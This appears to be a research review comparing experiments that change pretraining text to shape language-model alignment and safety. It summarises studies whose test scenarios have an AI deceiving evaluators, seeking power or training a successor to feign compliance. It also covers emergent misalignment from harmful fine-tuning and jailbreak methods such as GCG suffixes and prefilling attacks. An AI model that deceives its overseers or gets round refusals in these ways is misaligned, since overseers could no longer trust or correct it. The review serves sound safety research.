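| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
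| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement in the Instruct branch comes with fine-tuning. The later rise on SORRY-Bench, from 3.0 to 3.9 per cent, is about four more unsafe answers and could easily be chance. The rise on AILuminate is much larger, from about 58 unsafe answers to 118. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches on both tests, the same direction that Lu and colleagues found in their experiment.

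The measured rate of helping with harmful requests depends heavily on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judging model puts it at 55.4 per cent for the base model and still 24.1 per cent for the final Instruct model. The rate falls a long way under both judges.

These comparisons are observational, because many things change from one checkpoint to the next. The Instruct and Think branches have different data and training objectives, so Latif and colleagues don't attribute the gap between them to reasoning. The base model also received plain text prompts while the later models received a chat format, so some of the drop from 39.0 per cent may reflect the format. All twelve models share a single base, so the table can't show how a different pretraining corpus would have changed the results.

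### One run and an old corpus

A released model is one sample of what its recipe can produce, so any comparison with it needs an estimate of how much two unmodified runs differ. The original Pythia release has one run per size and corpus. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) added nine more seeds for each of five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters. For the larger OLMo 2 1B, the Allen Institute released midtraining runs with three seeds. Testing all three models on the same disposition items would give a first, rough estimate of how much the order of midtraining text matters by itself. This estimate would understate the variation between models trained from scratch, because all three start from the same pretraining run.

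Branching has a similar limit, because every branch inherits what the model learned before the fork, and another checkpoint might react differently to the same text. Forking early also produces a weak model. The models that Lu and colleagues trained scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, the same as guessing, so that test could not have shown whether the safety text harmed their knowledge.

The corpora behind these suites are also getting old. Almost all the text about AI in the Pythia and OLMo 2 training data predates ChatGPT. A researcher can add recent pages after branching from a checkpoint, but the model then trains on them late, at a lower learning rate, and after it has already learned what an AI is from older text. Only a full run on a newer corpus would show whether including those pages throughout pretraining gives the same result.

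## What did changing the text about AI in a DataComp-LM corpus show?

Branching from a checkpoint only changes the data a model is trained on late in training. Tice and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on the DataComp-LM corpus, at an estimated $35,000 each, so that they could change the text about AI from the first batch onwards. They were testing self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that if much of the training text about AI systems describes them deceiving people or seizing power, a model may come to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then do so itself when it acts as one.

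Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data reduced how often the base models chose a misaligned action, from 45 to 9 per cent. An effect that large is hard to dismiss, but it is much less certain how far it extends beyond the questions used to measure it.

### Four versions of one corpus

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters. Midtraining used 25 billion tokens of long DataComp-LM documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality mix called ClimbMix, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. The models were trained on different text about AI at both stages.

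| Arm | Pretraining | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Filtered | Same length, pages about AI replaced | Same length, pages about AI replaced |
| Misaligned-AI documents | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens | Unfiltered text plus 0.5 billion |
| Aligned-AI documents | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens | Unfiltered text plus 0.5 billion |

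Tice and colleagues started the unfiltered arm from the checkpoint from Deep Ignorance, a project on filtering selected technical topics out of pretraining data, and ran only the midtraining themselves. They pretrained the other arms with that project's settings, so every arm used the same recipe.

The blocklist for the filtered arm drops any page that contains a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF". It also drops pages that combine a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set that showed machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and they accepted many false positives to achieve this. Technical terms like "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers, and one discarded page was a report of a public meeting on the ethics of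 military AI. The filter therefore removed neutral and favourable writing about AI from the training data, as well as the frightening kind.

Several language models wrote the synthetic documents, about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned for each of 2,671 test questions. The documents took the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries. In each one, an AI faces a situation like the one in the question, chooses one of two actions, and has a reason for rejecting the other.

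### The questions

The test has 4,174 questions, each a scenario with two options. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote them based on published texts on AI safety. The 2,671 "Article" questions come from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and serve as a held-out set, because the researchers generated no documents for them.

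In one Article question, an AI is designing its successor. It can train the successor to adopt the developers' written goals, or to appear compliant to evaluators while being loyal to the AI's own values. The prompt tells the model being tested that it is an AI, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option.

A strong model can tell which options the answer key marks as misaligned. When Tice and colleagues checked the key with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, it chose those options less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

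### What the base models chose

| Arm | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions with no matching documents. The misaligned documents added six points on the questions they were written for and none on the others.

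The filtered arm matters most for ordinary corpora, because it tests the effect of text that people wrote. Tice and colleagues take its lower scores as evidence that the usual discussion of AI makes models less aligned. But a model that has read almost nothing about AI may just have a vaguer idea of what an AI would do. The filtered model's personality scores on TRAIT support this reading, because they were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. They were also worse on the three dark traits, even though filtering improved the alignment scores.

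Order bias is unlikely to explain the gap, though the unfiltered model had the strongest bias of any arm. If a model's real rate of misaligned choices were 31 per cent on every question, a bias that made it pick the first option 65 per cent of the time would raise its averaged score to only about 33 per cent.

### After post-training

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using data from OLMo 3. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got the synthetic documents only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic, at the end. The table gives misaligned choices on the Article questions. "Plain" means the system prompt says only that the model is an AI assistant, and "HHH" means it also says the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless.

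| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain | Post-trained, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Aligned, last billion tokens | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Misaligned, last billion tokens | 74% | 48% | 43% |
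| OLMo 2 7B, as released | – | 13% | 8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, as released | – | 14% | 13% |

After post-training, the aligned-document model still chose the misaligned option 25 points less often than the unfiltered model when both were given the HHH prompt. But the post-training was a mild test of whether the difference would persist. With the plain prompt, it changed the unfiltered model's rate by only four points and the filtered model's hardly at all. Tice and colleagues point out that the post-training's safety examples deal mostly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas their questions are about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They leave open whether the difference would survive post-training aimed at those behaviours.

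The two released OLMo models suggest another reason for caution. Neither was trained on such documents, yet both scored about as well as the aligned-document model. They differ from it in too many ways to isolate a cause, but evidently a model can get a low score on this test without those documents.

Adding the documents late worked surprisingly well. Half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of the run gave the same 9 per cent under the HHH prompt as 5.5 billion spread throughout. If compute scales with tokens, that last stage takes roughly 40 GPU-hours, not counting post-training, so a group with a modest budget could repeat it many times.

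### The misaligned model that improved

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout started with a higher rate than the unfiltered model but ended with a lower one. With the HHH prompt, the final rates were 21 per cent and 34 per cent respectively. Its rate had already fallen sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when misaligned documents still made up the same proportion of its training data as before. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup that would explain this.

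They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may give a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can then target more easily. Other researchers have reported a similar effect for toxic text. If so, it is odd that the models given the same kind of document late stayed worse than the unfiltered one. Perhaps a model needs more training after seeing such documents to separate knowledge of the behaviour from predicting it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

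Whatever the cause, the result shows that a base model's score does not always predict the outcome after post-training. A developer who had chosen between these two corpora by their base models' scores would have picked the one that ended up worse. The result also weakens the simplest version of the self-fulfilling idea, in which more stories about bad AI always produce a worse assistant.

### The cost in capability

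After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49 per cent accuracy on seven capability tests, the model trained with aligned documents throughout averaged 45 per cent, and the two late-insertion models each averaged 47 per cent. On some tests, the model with documents throughout fell much further than its average did, from 85 to 74 per cent on ARC-Easy (science questions) and from 66 to 55 per cent on PIQA (everyday physics). Tice and colleagues describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, which fits that model's drop from 53 to 51 per cent but not the late-insertion models' drop to 47 per cent.

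The researchers suspect that part of the loss arose because the makers of DataComp-LM had tuned its corpus on several of these tests. Chance may also explain part of it. When the researchers added the same kind of aligned documents to the filtered corpus, accuracy on ARC-Easy and PIQA stayed level with the unfiltered model, but accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 35 to 24 per cent. Because the losses appeared on different tests in different runs, they look more like variation between runs than a consistent effect of the documents.

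### Documents written from the test

The most serious objection is that the researchers generated the documents from the test questions. If they train a model on thousands of articles in which an AI declines to mislead its evaluators, and then ask the model whether an AI would mislead its evaluators, a good score may mean only that the model memorized the articles.

The researchers answer this objection with the textbook questions, which do rule out memory of particular scenarios. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both concern the risks that AI safety writers discuss most, so the subject and style were not held out.

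In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction in midtraining, both on filtered text. One consisted of classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special token, and the model was then asked to act as that being during testing. Both did much worse than the targeted documents, although the novels alone contained 881 million tokens, compared with half a billion in the targeted set. The researchers say the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test questions. They also suggest that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, and that models of this size may be too weak to apply a lesson from a friendly adventure to a high-stakes decision.

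The effect on personality test scores also appears narrow. Aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but left its Big Five scores almost unchanged. Post-training removed most of the differences between arms.

### One run per arm, one choice per question

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition. They justify this by citing work that found training to be fairly stable across seeds, and by averaging over eight versions of each prompt. Varying the prompts doesn't measure how much results differ between training runs, so the published error bars of one or two points are too small for comparing corpora.

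The aligned-document result held in six base models, which received the documents at three different stages and on either filtered or unfiltered text. All six chose the misaligned option on between 1 and 9 per cent of Article questions. They descend from four separate pretraining runs, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the result. The filtering result depends on only one pair of runs, and the six-point rise from misaligned documents could easily be chance. The late versions are much better evidence that such documents can do harm, since they raised the rate by more than 20 points and did so on the held-out questions too.

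Every question is a single choice between two written actions. The researchers say that models of this size can't manage long tasks with tools, and that they preferred to use their compute for more experimental arms than for fewer, stronger models. That was sensible for a first experiment, but a model that picks "report the failure" from a list may not report a failed backup when it is running the backups itself.

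A smaller concern is that the multiple-choice data in midtraining makes it hard to tell how strong the disposition was after pretraining alone. The data was introduced at the same time as the last of the synthetic documents, and most models reached their final rate early in midtraining. Every arm got the same amount of this data, so it can't by itself explain a difference between arms.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

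Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer can make it broadly misaligned, which is called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less affected than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the aligned-document model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

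The researchers report this as a negative result. It also helps validate their test, because the damaged models chose the misaligned option far more often than before.

By contrast, misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels when the researchers fine-tuned their models on another 1.86 million harmless conversations about Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The aligned documents thus seem to give a model a default that ordinary training doesn't erase but that a small amount of harmful data can override.

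### Giving the assistant a voice in the corpus

The added documents in that experiment mostly describe AI systems from the outside. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead put the assistant's own comments into the pretraining text, using Dolma 3 rather than the DataComp-LM corpus. They prepared the data in four steps:

1. A classifier scored every document in a 500-billion-token sample for harmful content.
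2. The researchers selected all the documents above a threshold and an equal amount of other text, about 10 per cent of documents in total.
3. A language model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment there. It based the comment on a constitution, here a list of 35 principles on matters such as honesty, harm and power.
4. A special marker went in front of each comment. The same marker later opened the assistant's turns in post-training.

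The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55 per cent of the training text. The classifier was a crude measure of harm. When a stronger model reviewed 975 documents that the classifier had rated "severe", it agreed on under 3 per cent and judged 61 per cent benign.

Minder and colleagues compared five arms: no comments, harmful documents removed, comments throughout, comments only in midtraining, and comments at both stages. They trained a model for each arm at two scales, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. A pretraining run took about 790 GPU-hours at the smaller scale and 6,300 at the larger. Writing the comments for the larger scale took another 13,000 GPU-hours.

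They also controlled the data order more tightly than Tice and colleagues could. Every arm trained on the same documents in the same positions, and the models could not use a comment when predicting the text after it, so adding comments didn't reorder or alter the rest of the data.

After identical fine-tuning, the models took three kinds of test. ConstitutionEval has 678 scenarios, each with four options, one of which follows the constitution. In AIRiskDilemmas, from an earlier research group, the model chooses between two actions, and the score is how often it picks one that involves a risk such as deception or power-seeking. Eight further tests measured whether jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, could make the models help with harmful requests.

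Comments throughout pretraining gave better results than comments in midtraining alone on the first two kinds of test, and the advantage grew with scale. It rose from about 4 to 19 points on AIRiskDilemmas, and from about 7 to 14 on the hardest third of ConstitutionEval. Compared with no comments, the gain on AIRiskDilemmas rose from about 2 points to 18, so a researcher who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that comments made almost no difference to the models' choices on that test. For resisting jailbreaks, comments in midtraining alone were enough.

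The dilemmas are stronger evidence than ConstitutionEval, because Minder and colleagues did not aim their training at the dilemmas, while ConstitutionEval is derived from the same constitution as the comments. An audit found only 43 per cent of the dilemmas' original risk labels clearly correct, so the researchers kept only the dilemmas with those labels. Including the other dilemmas did not change the ranking of the models.

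The gains also depended on post-training. The fine-tuning answers came from the same language model and constitution as the comments. When the researchers used ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the benefit on AIRiskDilemmas disappeared. In their account, post-training has to attach the assistant to the character that pretraining created, a link they call persona binding. A developer who fine-tunes on someone else's conversations might therefore get little from this method.

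Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the models' values, but the models with comments throughout kept their lead. Resistance to jailbreaks was more fragile. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, but mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back down.

Like the earlier study, this one has a single run per arm, and its post-training stopped at supervised fine-tuning. The growth from 2 to 18 points therefore comes from comparing four runs, and it needs repeating before anyone extrapolates it to larger models.

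### Early or late?

The two studies seem to conflict on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from documents added at the end, while Minder and colleagues found that late comments had little effect on values.

The comparison by Minder and colleagues isolates timing better, because they trained both arms on the same comments. In the other study, the model with documents throughout was trained on about eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the late versions, so timing and amount changed together. But timing wasn't the only difference between the two comment arms. The late arm's final stage took about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000, because the software put only one commented document in each training sequence.

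Differences between the tests may explain the rest. The aligned documents describe almost exactly the choices in the Article questions, so seeing them late in training is probably enough to teach a model what an AI does in those situations. The dilemmas require the model to extend general principles to new cases, which may take longer exposure. Testing the public models from Tice and colleagues on AIRiskDilemmas would help check this explanation.

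A smaller study shows that the effect of text added late in training can easily be lost. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. This model scored 77 per cent on their own 26-question test, against 40 per cent for a model fine-tuned on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favours the model trained on documents, because they contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens, against 0.19 million in the questions and answers.

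The advantage disappeared after instruction-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect of the documents that Tice and colleagues added late persisted through training on millions of conversations, but those documents contained about a hundred times as many tokens. The amount of text is the most obvious explanation for the difference, though the two studies also used different models, training methods and tests.

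## What have experiments with harmful text in open corpora shown?

Developers still filter offensive text out of their training data, usually on the grounds that a model can't repeat text it wasn't trained on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus before a separate stage of safety post-training. But a model trained on few insults may also be worse at recognising them, and several groups have trained models on public corpora to see what happens when they remove, rewrite, label or add harmful text.

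### Rewriting and labelling harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the information in harmful pages while changing how the pages present it. They prepared the data in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of FineWeb pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5, and gave a reason for each score.
2. Two classifiers extended the scoring to the whole corpus. One was a 7-billion-parameter language model with the same instructions, the other a small embedding model fine-tuned on scored pages. Each page got the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful pages but raises more false alarms.
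3. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote harmful pages as lectures, podcasts or conversations that explain what is wrong with the content. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a talk between a parent and child about racism. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.
4. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles, which they call moral education.
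5. A special marker went into unsafe passages at random positions, equal to 5 per cent of the passage's length. Safe text never contained it.

SafeBeam, an algorithm for generating text, uses the marker to choose between several candidate continuations. At each step it discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next, then picks the most probable of the rest.

All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and used the published settings of SmolLM2, a small open model from Hugging Face. The corpus was about 600 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Every model then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests from four public collections that a model complies with.

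After instruction tuning, the rate was low for every model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's school math problems and tested it again, because even harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals.

| Training data | Attack success after mathematics | Nine capability tests, average |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
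| Refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Adding the markers lowered the rate to about 8 per cent, though that figure probably depends on SafeBeam. When the researchers used the markers only during instruction tuning, the rate stayed at about 30 per cent.

Surprisingly, removing harmful text made the model slightly easier to attack (second row). Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model never learned what unsafe requests look like. But they give only one figure per arm, and a five-point gap could come from variation between training runs. Their classifiers also marked many harmless pages as unsafe, so the "safe" arm lost much ordinary text. The fall from 43.8 to 20.0 per cent is much less likely to be due to chance, though some of it may reflect extra training on refusals.

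The capability scores hardly changed. Maini and colleagues' averages for the first two rows differ by only 0.1 points, although they warn that training on safe pages alone risks losing facts.

They also found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. A later test of SafeLM, their released model, was less favourable. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM gave helpful answers to 88.7 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7 per cent for their own baseline, and followed precise formatting instructions about half as often. It refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare. The two models had different post-training, which may explain these differences.

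### When to introduce the changed text

Maini and colleagues used the altered text from the first batch onwards. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the same data sources, recipe and budget of 600 billion tokens, but varied when the altered text was introduced. One model trained from the start on a mix that included the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. Two others trained on pages scored as safe for the first 20 or 60 per cent of training, then switched to that mix. A fourth stayed on safe pages throughout.

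The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. Ordinary sampling here means picking each token at random from the ten most likely, weighted by probability.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised suffix | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

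The suffix in the last row is a string of apparent nonsense that an algorithm called GCG tunes until the model complies. SafeBeam's better results with an early start in the other rows make sense, because the method works only if the model predicts the marker well, and a model that starts early sees the marker more often. Sam and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using the internal activity of models that started early.

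Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four. This agrees with the earlier result but doesn't independently support it, because all five researchers also worked on *Safety Pretraining* and reused its data.

In this experiment, models that started on the altered mix earlier also trained on more of it. A model that started at the beginning of training had 600 billion tokens of the mix, one that started 20 per cent of the way through had 480 billion, and one that started 60 per cent of the way through had 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that amount alone can't explain the results, because the model with the most altered text was not always the safest. But amount could still explain them if a moderate amount works better than a large one. The error bars come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't measure variation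 between training runs.

Average capability scores fell slightly with a later start, from 37.2 per cent when starting at 0 per cent of training to 35.6 per cent when starting at 60 per cent. More than half of that drop comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where scores fell from 12.7 to 5.8 per cent. Rewritten pages may preserve facts that a model trained only on safe pages misses.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

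Li, Tang and colleagues argue that a model trained on a perfectly safe corpus could still give harmful answers, because it can combine harmless statements into a harmful one. They tested this with invented drugs and effects, which let them control every sentence. A statement can start with a drug and name its effect, or start with an effect and name a drug that causes it. They count a statement as harmful only if it starts with a dangerous effect and names a drug that causes it, because that would tell a poisoner which drug to use.

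They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then attacked them by supplying the first word of the answer and, separately, by fine-tuning them on harmless examples.

- With the harmful statements removed, the attacks succeeded 30.6 and 43.2 per cent of the time.
- With the harmful statements rewritten as warnings, they succeeded 43.0 and 62.0 per cent of the time.
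- With every mention of a dangerous effect removed, they almost never succeeded, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

The filtered model's training data still included the fact that a drug leads to heart failure, and the model learned from harmless cases how to work back from an effect to a drug. It combined the two to reach the forbidden answer. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators, which produced some unsafe pictures even when every training image had passed a safety filter.

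The proposed remedy adds regular safety reflections to the training text. The researchers split each document into segments of about 100 words and used a small classifier to write a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. An unsafe verdict comes with a marker that ends the text. After training, the model writes these verdicts on its own output and stops after an unsafe one.

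Their main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Every arm used the same architecture, pretraining budget and fine-tuning sources. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

| Where the reflections appear | Prefilling attack | GCG suffix attack |
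|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% |

Most of the gain comes from post-training, and reflections in pretraining alone did not improve the finished assistant. The first-person comments that Minder and colleagues tested also needed matching post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues don't report repeating this comparison with different random seeds. But using reflections at both stages also gave the lowest attack rates at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

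After harmful fine-tuning, the attack rate is 7.0 per cent if the provider mixes 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and makes every answer begin with a reflection, but 79.5 per cent without those controls. The method therefore offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can retrain the model without the controls.

### Removing a subject altogether

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had the narrower aim of making openly released models that lack knowledge of dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and dangerous uses), so that nobody could bring it out by retraining.

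The experiment filtered a deduplicated version of the DataComp-LM corpus in up to two stages. A keyword list first flagged documents containing at least two terms from the field being filtered. In the two-stage version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, such as those on general biology. The strictest filter used only the keyword list and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents.

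All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. As in the experiment on text about AI, the models given filtered data trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach that total.

The classifier used about 0.8 per cent as many operations as training one model. Filtering took a larger share of machine time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,900 GPU-hours, roughly a seventh of what Tice and colleagues needed for a training run with the same settings. But a corpus needs filtering only once, however many models train on it.

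The filtered models scored at about chance on a test of the removed subject when they had to answer without a list of options. Their scores did not clearly fall on the rest of MMLU or on three tests of language and common sense. The models also stayed well below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject.

O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. They repeated each attack at least three times but report only one trained model for each filter.

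Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same drop in medical skill, removing individual tokens harmed the models' other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better in larger models, and the largest filtered models learned medicine as slowly as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

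### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added harmful text to the training data. They trained OLMo models with a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the training text. They trained two models with different seeds for each mix.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the network's internal activity, but there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

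E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i.

Steering a model means pushing its activity along the direction for a concept, such as toxicity, while it generates text. If the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. In a toy network, the direction for a rare concept overlapped less with others as the researchers added examples of that concept. They expected more toxic text to have the same effect in a language model, which would make toxicity easier to suppress without damaging anything else.

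Perspective API, an automated tool, scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of text about 13 demographic groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Method of detoxification | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
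| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the base model more toxic, but after each method of detoxification it was less toxic than the model trained only on C4. The gain is small enough to be noise after supervised fine-tuning, but large after DPO and steering. When 4chan's share of the training data exceeded 10 per cent, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model.

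Strong steering harmed the model trained on 4chan more, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, against 2.88 for the C4 model. With weak steering, which gives a fairer comparison, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.65 and a toxicity of 16.3. The C4 model with medium steering was worse on both, with a loss of 2.72 and a toxicity of 28.3.

Li, Chen and colleagues added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of C4, so the models trained on those posts also saw more text, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. Comparison models trained on extra C4 instead would have separated the effect of toxic text from that of longer training. The paper also describes C4 as almost free of toxic text, but GPT-4o labelled about 2 per cent of its pages toxic, so the experiment compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot.

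The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, suffix attacks succeeded on 38.5 per cent of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the C4 model. The 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about five points.

### Should developers filter harmful text?

The main argument for filtering out harmful text is that a model can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have, however someone prompts it. Others object that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of question.

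People also disagree about what counts as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, includes a sentence about how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. One annotator would have kept the sentence because patients would lose health information without it.

Most of these results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knows a subject, while Maini and colleagues tested whether it goes along with a request. A model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense would appear safe on the first kind of test but could appear unsafe on the second. The judge in *Beyond Safe Data*, for instance, was instructed to count any expression of willingness as a successful attack. Li, Chen and colleagues mainly measured the tone of the text, which depends very little on technical knowledge.

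The filters also remove different kinds of text. Dual-use biology is a narrow field that would be hard for a model to reconstruct from other pages. Insults and everyday dishonesty use common words and ideas, so a model can probably produce them whatever the filter removes.

Maini and colleagues found that rewriting worked better than filtering, while Li, Tang and colleagues found the reverse in their artificial world. The results probably differ because a rewritten warning still names the drug, and the attacker needed only the name. If so, rewriting would suit a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests, while filtering would suit one who wants to keep the information out of the model.

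Studies also disagree on whether a model must read about a harm before it can learn to refuse related requests. The two studies that trained some models only on safe pages suggest that it must, but both come from one team and include few training runs. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models could still learn aligned behaviour on medicine, the subject removed from their training data. Medicine is not a hostile subject, so this result only partly answers the concern, but it makes a general rule against filtering hard to defend.

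On present evidence, filtering looks like the right choice for narrow technical knowledge, at least in models with open weights. For toxic language, keeping a moderate amount in the training data and relying on post-training may well work better, but the direct evidence comes from models with a billion parameters. That approach also doesn't suit anyone who uses the base model without post-training, since toxic text made the base model more toxic.

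### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The attack rates reported for these methods are hard to compare across papers because even the baselines differ. On a test that Maini and colleagues wrote for base models, their baseline model complied with 44 per cent of harmful prompts. Li, Tang and colleagues ran the same test on their own baseline model, which has the same architecture and size, and reported 9.9 per cent. The two models were trained on different data mixes and different numbers of tokens, and the judge may also have differed.

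Capability scores can be just as misleading. The model trained only on safe pages scored 34.6 per cent on TriviaQA in *Safety Pretraining* but 6.0 per cent in the timing study. The two studies used the same recipe, and their scores on the other shared tests agree within about four points, so the researchers probably ran TriviaQA differently the second time.

| Study | Corpus | Model and tokens | Held fixed | What the figure measures | Repeats | Result |
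|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, code, mathematics, synthetic text | 1.7 billion; 600 billion | Recipe, most of the post-training | Harmful requests accepted after mathematics fine-tuning | One figure per arm | 38.8% to 20.0% without markers |
| Sam and colleagues | Same sources | 1.7 billion; 600 billion | Recipe, data sources, post-training | Harmful requests accepted, by starting point | Five samples of answers per model | Best start varies with decoding |
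| Li, Tang and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion; 100 billion | Architecture, budget, fine-tuning sources | Harmful requests accepted after a prefilled opening | One figure per arm, four model sizes | 64.2% to 7.5% |
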